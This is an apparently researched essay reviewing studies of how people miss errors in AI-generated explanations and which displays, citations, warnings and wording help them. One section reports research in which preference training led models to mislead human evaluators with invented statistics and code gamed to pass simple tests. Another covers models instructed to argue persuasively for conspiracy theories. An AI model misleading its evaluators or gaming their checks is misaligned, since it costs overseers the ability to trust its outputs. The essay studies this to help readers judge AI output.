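Stated confidence can be far too high and still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate for the 87 that were valid and still open was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). The problems it solved still tended to have higher estimates than the ones it didn't (AUC 0.714, where 0.5 is chance). It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared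 with five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore ignore the percentages and still start with the highest-rated problems. The AUC is a rough estimate because there were only nine solutions, some of which used related arguments.

Those forecasts were made before the model had attempted the problems, and confidence can be more informative once the model has an answer to judge. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUC of 0.500 before it attempted them, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. On other tasks, confidence may be uninformative. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to tell which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong.

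*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside language models that tracked accuracy well but was nearly unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal made calibration four to seven times better.

Even a reader who could see a model's internal confidence would miss many errors, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. Yona and colleagues report that its AUC, a measure of this separation, is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by discarding the least confident answers, a reader would have to discard 52% of the right ones. With an AUC of 0.85, the reader would still lose about 28% of them.

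## Why readers miss errors in long explanations

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge one answer at a time. A long explanation contains dozens of claims, and readers who believe it accept all of them. Suppose a text contains 40 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of such texts contain at least one error.

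Now suppose readers catch 30% of errors. Each claim then has a 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 chance of being an error that they miss, and the share of texts with at least one missed error is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^40 ≈ 0.43

To get this share down to 5%, readers would have to catch about 94% of errors, or the model would have to get 99.8% of its claims right.

The inputs are made up, but an error in half of all answers is plausible. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fletcher and Verckist in which 45% of AI responses had at least one significant problem, often with their sources.

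The 55% is probably too high for a model with this error rate, because errors tend to cluster. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes "hallucination snowballing", in which a model generates further false claims to support a wrong answer. A model that wrongly writes that the Suez Canal has locks may go on to explain how they work. If the 40 claims came in ten groups of four, with each group all right or all wrong, only 18% of texts would contain an error, but those texts would average more than four errors instead of one or two.

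Errors could be easier to notice when they cluster. A reader with a 30% chance of catching each of four false claims has a 76% chance of catching at least one. But this again assumes the chances are independent, and a reader who knows nothing about canals may well miss all four.

### Do explanations help people find the wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues, cited in the last section, designed their experiment to answer this question. Each participant judged eight answers to entrance-exam problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment. The participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the working that the model, DeepSeek R1, wrote before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show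 their users. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, which another model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

The paper gives the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of all judgments that were correct. Half the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers that people accepted is 1 + (share of right answers accepted) − 2 × (share of judgments that were correct).

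| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

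(Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, up to 1.4 points away from these.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full trace made just as many correct judgments, and they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by just as wide a margin. Palod and colleagues also say that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than they did when shown only the answer. The summary did that too, though by very little.

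The two best formats, the trace and the two-sided arguments, differ in how readily people accepted answers. Acceptance was 8.3 points lower with the two-sided arguments, for right and wrong answers alike. In this experiment, that is better if believing a wrong answer does more harm than doubting a right one. But with a model that is right 95% of the time, switching from the trace to the two-sided arguments would lead readers to reject 19 more right answers for each additional wrong one they rejected.

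False trust was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument. The paper's introduction, however, says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the bare answer. The one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right ones by more.

With about 200 judgments per group, the experiment is too small to rank the formats. The largest gap in correct judgments was 6.6 points, and two equally good formats would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five, even if every judgment were independent. The most solid result is that people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, although they knew their job was to judge the answers and were paid to get it right. Someone reading for another purpose would probably catch fewer errors.

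### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts with help from "Theta", an invented assistant whose replies the researchers prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was wrong half the time. Some of its replies came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong replies.

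| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave answers without an explanation, people agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what people already thought. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, with the share falling from 65% to 28%.

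Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When participants opened a source for a wrong answer, they still got the question wrong 63% of the time, even though the sources were mostly accurate. When they didn't open one, they got it wrong 76% of the time. Participants chose when to click, so some of the difference may be because those who clicked were already suspicious.

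Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, disproving the answer within a few lines. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People agreed with the contradictory replies 70% of the time and with the consistent ones 83% of the time. The contradictions arose by accident, and the two sets of replies answered different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

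### A wrong explanation can be worse than none

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations with the evidence behind them. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

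| What people saw with the claim | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably fix this, even though they usually contained the evidence people needed. The two-sided arguments made people less likely to follow a verdict, whether it was wrong or right, much as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

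The explanations were still useful on average. People who read them got 74% of claims right in about one minute per claim, while people who read the passages got 73% right in two and a half minutes. Ten passages come to nearly 1,900 words, which would take about seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so people must have skimmed them. But people who read the explanations would have been right more often, about 78% of the time, if they had always agreed with ChatGPT instead of judging the explanations themselves.

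If these rates held for other models, readers would do better on average with explanations than with passages once a model was right more than about 70% of the time. Explanations could then be worth using even though readers would still miss 65% of the errors. The exact threshold is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

### Programmers and doctors miss them too

Most people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject, but the evidence suggests that professionals don't do much better.

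*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Its opening example is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. A model's assertion for this function skips every pair of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing an entry with itself. It would wrongly reject the correct result for a list with two fives, even though two equal numbers are as close as possible.

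The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both. Comments explaining the assertions did not improve their accuracy overall. They were less accurate with poor comments than with good ones, yet more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). When ten developers talked through their reasoning, they often compared the parts of an assertion with the function's description. A missing condition is easier to spot this way than one that is present but subtly wrong.

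In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time but missed 39% of the incorrect answers, even though all 12 had tested code from at least one answer. Seven said that when they missed an error, ChatGPT's clear and thorough explanations had convinced them.

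*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Each suggestion was only a category, with no prose, so fluent writing can't fully explain overreliance. A real product with such a high error rate would probably have lost its users' trust.

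Doctors can sense that something is wrong with a model's answer and still not correct it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* had physicians diagnose a case on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help. Yet the physicians tended to rate those answers neutrally or negatively. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to more than 5,000.

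### How the errors get through

The simplest reason is that readers often have nothing to compare a claim with. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time. People who said they might have solved the problem with more time and people who said they couldn't solve it both scored 47%. None of the explanations raised the last group's score above 59%. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a study of 27 people's brain activity, likewise links spotting false content to retrieving memories and matching meanings, neither of which a reader can do without a relevant memory.

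Expertise in the general area may not be enough to catch an error, because the reader needs to know the particular fact. An engineer may understand canal locks and still not know that the Suez Canal has none. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* found no significant relation between programmers' expertise in a topic and how often they missed errors, although 12 people are too few to rule one out.

Readers are also more likely to miss an error when the statements around it are true, because they reasonably trust a text more after finding that several of its claims are right. Suppose half of all authors get 99% of their claims right and the other half get 80% right. A claim by an unknown author then has an 89.5% chance of being right. After a reader has confirmed ten claims by that author, the chance that the next one is right rises to 97%.

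That inference works if an author is about equally reliable throughout a text. But a language model is most likely to go wrong where facts are rare or easily confused, and the claims that readers can confirm from memory are mostly common knowledge. A reader who confirms that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea therefore has little evidence that the text is also right about the locks.

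Readers can find some errors without outside knowledge by looking for contradictions, since a contradiction proves that at least one statement is false. In the study by Si and colleagues, this was the most common way that people who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, accounting for 41% of cases. But this check misses errors in a text that is consistent and wrong. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed a participant who asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and its answer followed from that assumption. The participant accepted the answer until a source revealed the mistake.

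Readers who look only for contradictions will catch careless errors but miss those that fit the rest of the explanation. Snowballing, in which a model adds details that fit its first mistake, makes such errors even harder to notice.

Text may even reassure readers regardless of its content. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), explanations of an energy forecast made two AI judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, more confident but not more accurate. A control experiment indicated that the presence of text alone raised their confidence. This is at best a hint about human readers, but it fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers.

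Finally, checking takes time. If each of the 40 claims takes two minutes to look up, checking them all takes 80 minutes and finds 0.8 errors on average, or one for every 100 minutes of work. That isn't worth it for a holiday itinerary. A drug dose is worth checking, but a reader would look up only the dose and skip the other 39 claims. Someone who doesn't know which claims matter may skip an important one.

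People seem to check less when checking takes more effort. The programmers in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* often missed errors that they could have found only by running code or reading long documentation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

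### When training rewards what readers miss

If raters miss well-supported errors, preference training can teach a model to support its errors well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in two small models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators judged the models' output from before and after training.

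| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Predicted general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three cases. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, it defended wrong answers with invented statistics, more consistent arguments and subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the three to five tests evaluators typically tried. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's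 program, which passed 27% of a full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58%.

The evaluators were still making an effort. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and ran more tests on it. But the evaluators were short of time. Those doing the reading task had three minutes for a passage that would take about fifteen minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward was also crude by design, since code that passes two simple tests can still be far from correct.

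When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. Developers now do much of a model's training on maths and code that a program can check, so the programming result may apply less to current models. The reading result could still apply to subjects such as history or business advice, where no program can check whether an argument is sound and a rater has only a few minutes to judge it.

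### Do better models make the errors harder to see?

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find because the obvious ones are likely to disappear first. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, about two-thirds of the 187 people who used language models had come across hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. That sign doesn't help when a false statement is as well written as the text around it. The survey could also only count errors that people had noticed, which are probably easier to spot.

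There is little direct evidence about the newest models. Kaufman and Murali's paper dates from July 2026, but its assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did use several frontier models, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

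The models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and reported more trust in AI after talking to them. So a capable model can build a convincing case for a false claim, and readers don't reliably distinguish it from a case for a true one. But these models were instructed to argue for the theories, and a model may argue less convincingly for a mistake it makes by accident. The truth also had some advantages, since arguing against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for them.

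### When an explanation makes checking easy

Some explanations make a claim easier to check. Someone who hears that 91 isn't a prime number must either trust the speaker or look for its factors. If the speaker adds that 91 is 7 × 13, the listener can check it in seconds, because multiplying is much easier than finding the factors. By contrast, "the canal has locks because the two seas differ in level" adds a reason that is no easier to check than the original claim.

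The results of the study by Palod and colleagues fit this idea when split by how familiar people were with the problem. Explanations helped most when people thought they might solve a problem given more time, which suggests they could follow a solution without being able to produce one. Their accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 62% with the full trace and 64% with arguments for and against. It was only 52% with a summary of the reasoning, which leaves out steps a reader could check. People who already knew the solution did no better with any explanation than without one. These subgroups were small and people placed themselves in them, so the pattern needs a larger test.

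An explanation also makes an answer easy to check when it contains a contradiction. The figures for Brazil and South America let anyone who can do rough division reject the answer without looking anything up. But an easy check only helps readers who think to make it, and the benefit in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was modest. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory replies, compared with about 73% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation.

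Easy checks can also test the wrong thing. In a study by Wen and colleagues, some evaluators judged programs, which they could run, and others judged arguments about a passage. Before the model's training, the evaluators who judged programs accepted fewer wrong answers. But once the model had learned to pass simple tests, the evaluators learned much less from running them.

This may be why comments helped Kaufman and Murali's programmers so little. An accurate comment restates the assertion in English, but the programmer still has to work out whether the rule is right. For the function that looks for close numbers, a single test on a list containing two fives would reveal the error, because the function correctly reports a close pair and the assertion rejects that result.

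## What helps readers trust the right things

A remedy that makes readers accept fewer wrong answers may only make them more suspicious of every answer. Suppose readers accept 80% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowers those shares to 60% and 40%, readers avoid some errors but reject twice as many right answers. The gap is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would be better at it if they still accepted 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

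General suspicion is sometimes useful, for example when a mistake could injure someone. But readers can decide to trust less without any help, so a remedy that needs new software or takes up their time should do more than make them generally suspicious.

### A display of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues proposed a display that would show readers which claims have support, which a label saying AI was involved doesn't do. The display uses a score they call Provenance Density, based on whether web sources match the text's claims and whether the model gives consistent answers when someone repeats the question.

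A program first splits the text into factual claims and searches the web for each one. It keeps the top three results and gives each a weight:

w = reputation × match³

Reputation is 1 for government sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for most others. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised words that also appear in the search result. Cubing this share penalises partial matches, so a result with half the words counts an eighth as much as one with all of them.

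The model also answers the question five times, and another program looks for contradictions in each of the ten possible pairs of answers. If P is the share of pairs that contradict each other, the score is

D = (1 − P) × tanh[(1/5) × Σ over claims (Σ over sources w)^1.2]

The tanh function maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1, and the exponent of 1.2 gives extra credit when several sources match the same claim.

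The Suez paragraph contains four claims. If the search for each one finds Wikipedia, a government page and an ordinary website, all of which mention the Suez Canal, the weights for each claim add up to 2.5. Raising 2.5 to the power of 1.2 gives about 3, so the four claims total about 12. A fifth of that is 2.4, and tanh(2.4) is 0.98. If the five answers agree, the text scores 0.98. If one contradicts the other four, P is 0.4 and the score falls to 0.59.

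The false claim about locks adds as much to this score as the true ones. The claim's only capitalised words are "Suez" and "Canal", so a page explaining that the canal has no locks would count as a perfect match. The formula also adds up the claims without dividing by their number, so the score isn't a density. An unsupported claim doesn't lower the score, and a longer text has more chances to raise it.

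To test the display, Zhang and colleagues had 81 non-experts rate three academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The summaries covered silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were true, and others contained inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, written in the same scholarly style. Each person saw one summary with nothing added, one under a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a panel showing how many claims had been verified.

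| Shown with the summary | Fabricated: average rating | True: average rating | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

Without help, people rated the fabricated summaries slightly higher than the true ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance. With the panel, the gap was very large.

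But the panel was always right. The researchers gave every true summary a full panel, such as five out of five claims verified, and every fabricated one an empty panel. They didn't use their score to calculate the contents. The result therefore shows that people notice, understand and believe such a panel, but not that they became better at judging the text, since someone who looked only at the panel could have given perfect ratings.

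The real score did much worse when Zhang and colleagues calculated it for 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, 41 of which another model had judged to be hallucinations. Its AUC was 0.535, where 0.5 is chance, with a margin of error from 0.43 to 0.64. The web evidence alone scored 0.470 and the consistency check alone 0.601. The consistency check scored 0.918 on questions about recent events, but only three of those answers were hallucinations. Checking an answer took 17 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the type of question.

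In a rough calculation where each panel is either full or empty, an AUC of 0.535 means that true texts get a full panel only seven percentage points more often than false ones. If people's ratings depended only on the panel, the gap of 4.15 points would shrink to about 0.3. Fabrications that got a full panel by mistake would be rated about 8 out of 10, higher than with no panel.

Readers saw the panel with only one fabricated summary, the one about matcha, so the size of the effect may also depend on that text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result an upper bound on what the display could achieve.

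### Marking the doubtful passages

Models could also mark the uncertain parts of their answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
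|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One uncertainty score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Uncertain words shaded red | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading the words made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. None of the three methods significantly changed the gap, people's accuracy, or the time they took.

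The shading showed how low a probability the model had assigned to each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is doubtful. If "about" and "roughly" would both fit, the model may give each a probability of one half, and the word it uses turns red although no fact is in doubt. A false claim stays unmarked if the model gives its words a high probability. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text, which might explain why shading increased acceptance.

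The diagram had a different drawback, which was that people checked outside sources less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw only the answer, and they also searched the web less. They were less confident in their own answers, though no less accurate. Skipping outside checks would make sense if the scores were reliable, but the model had estimated them itself.

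Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlighting with two other remedies in an experiment with about 400 people. One task was to answer hard reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, and the other was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. The table covers only the reasoning questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

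| Form of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| An argument that doesn't state the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people follow less advice of either kind. They also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Leaving out the answer slowed people down more. On the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who got ordinary advice.

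Highlighting the facts that support an answer may be more useful than marking doubt. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to maths and reading questions, and they were faster when the model had highlighted the facts it relied on. But checking faster doesn't necessarily mean they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

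### Citations that few people open

A citation can help readers find errors if they open it, but it can also make an answer look better supported than it is. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The study didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

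The researchers showed some people random citations taken from other people's questions. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The paper counts the effect of random citations as an increase, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

Most people couldn't have known that the citations were irrelevant, because each appeared as a number and showed its web address only when someone moved the mouse over it. People did this for just under 10% of the cited answers. Part of the difference in results between relevant and random citations may therefore come from differences between the groups. People who did see a random citation's address trusted the chatbot's next answers no less than before.

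Making sources more visible doesn't necessarily make people read them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) studied 394 people who researched a controversial question with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. When the source details were always on screen, people moved the mouse over them about 25 times on average, compared with four or five times when they were hidden. Some of those movements may have been accidental, since a large panel is easy to cross. In every design, people opened fewer than one source on average. A sidebar of sources also made people agree more with claims about the topic, so visible sources can persuade people who don't read them.

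People also rarely open sources in ordinary use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches probably didn't need checking, but people may not check much more often when a task calls for it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest rate at which the students opened any chatbot's sources was only about 12%.

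People opened far more links in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where the screen had a search panel and the researchers asked after each question which sources people had used. The way a task is set up may therefore matter more than how the citations look.

Citations can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, as sources did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They may be more useful if they show exactly how the model reached a claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses how visitors use a website. In one example, it reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase. Hovering over the number shows that it covers only mobile users in South Africa, of whom 67.3% put something in their cart and 36% went on to the checkout. The reader can then check the figure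 by subtraction.

In one experiment with 90 people, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate than no explanation did. In another, also with 90 people, they made incorrect claims seem less accurate than either computer code or no explanation did. Together, the results suggest that the citations help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones. But the first experiment contained only correct claims, so the results don't show how much difference readers would see between correct and incorrect claims if they met both.

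### What warnings change

A general warning can make people trust AI less without protecting them from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used a deliberately one-sided ChatGPT article arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some people read a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false before the article. Others saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after it: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

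The explanation lowered people's trust in AI text in general, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. The short disclaimer had no significant effect on either. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, but only the correction and the explanation together eliminated it. The two experiments included 1,223 people. Specific corrections require someone to have already found the error, which is unlikely when a chatbot has written an answer for one person.

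Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, which reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, seems to have worked better. It widened the gap between how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice from 10 points to 27, and added almost no time. But it did not reliably improve results on the jar task. With three remedies and two tasks, there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one remedy would appear to work even if none did.

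If the effect is real, it may be because the question contained everything people needed to check the advice. Someone reading an article about tax policy has little to check it against, so they can do little with a reminder to check. According to *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people dislike vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and prefer advice to double-check or verify the results. That survey measured what people like, which may differ from what helps them.

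### Answering before looking

Readers could also commit to their own answer before they see the model's, so that they can compare the two. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a reader is right 60% of the time and a model 90% of the time, and that they make their errors independently. The model is then wrong 7% of the time when they agree and 14% of the time when they disagree. Disagreement therefore doubles the chance that the model is wrong, although it is still usually right. If the reader can only guess, the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not they agree.

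*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an answer, for example by withholding the AI's recommendation until they have made their own judgment. In single decisions, it has reduced overreliance more consistently than explanations have. But three versions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the versions that reduced overreliance the most also frustrated people the most.

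Answering a question before seeing advice isn't enough by itself to stop people from following bad advice. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, yet people who got ordinary advice on the reasoning questions still followed 56% of the bad advice that contradicted their first answer. Across all the groups, accuracy on these questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. People would have got 50% by always following the advice, and 62% by always choosing correctly between the advice and their own answer. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without that step. The first attempt also took people longer than considering the advice did.

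### Changing the prose itself

A shorter answer is less likely to contain an error only if it makes fewer claims. In the earlier example, where each claim had a 98% chance of being right, cutting the answer from 40 claims to ten would lower the chance of at least one error from 55% to 18%. Cutting adjectives wouldn't change that chance, but it would leave the reader more time to check the claims. Shorter explanations also remove a misleading cue. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

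Errors are easier to isolate when each sentence makes one checkable claim. For example, "Its carefully designed system of locks raises and lowers vessels between the two seas, ensuring smooth and reliable passage" becomes "The canal has locks", which a reader can look up in seconds. The indirect evidence that this helps is reasonably good. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. But separating claims can hide the connections between them. "Ships wait because the canal is narrow" also claims that the narrowness causes the wait, and that claim is lost if a writer splits the sentence in two.

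Hedges help if they appear more often on wrong claims than on right ones. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong, and it writes "probably" in 60% of those and 10% of the others. A claim with "probably" then has a 24% chance of being wrong, and one without it has a 2% chance. If the model hedges 60% of its claims, right or wrong, both chances are 5% and the word only adds length. Readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence, although that result was simulated.

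Developers can also make the words themselves easier to read. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* combines a language model with a second model that predicts how long people will look at each word before moving on. As the language model writes, it considers eight possible continuations and gives each a score:

total score = log P(text) + g × predicted reading time

Here P(text) is the probability the language model gives the text, and g is a setting. When g is zero, the model writes normally. A negative g shifts it towards words that people read quickly, and a positive g towards words they read slowly. The researchers trained the second model on the *EMTeC* recordings of people reading AI text.

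They generated easy (g = −2), normal (g = 0) and hard (g = 2) short stories, then tracked the eye movements of 12 native and 12 non-native English speakers reading them. On their first pass, native speakers spent about 13% less time per word on the easy stories than on the normal ones, and 34% more on the hard ones. For non-native speakers, the figures were 10% and 37%. Readers also found the stories harder as g increased, but about equally interesting.

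For native speakers, word length and familiarity explained the whole difference, so the method mainly replaces long, rare words with short, common ones. The easy stories also tended to have more words, so the time saved on a whole story is probably less than 13%.

### Could easier prose mislead more?

Because of the truth effect, simplifying a text could make its errors more believable along with its facts. The gaze-guided experiment didn't measure trust, and its texts were fiction.

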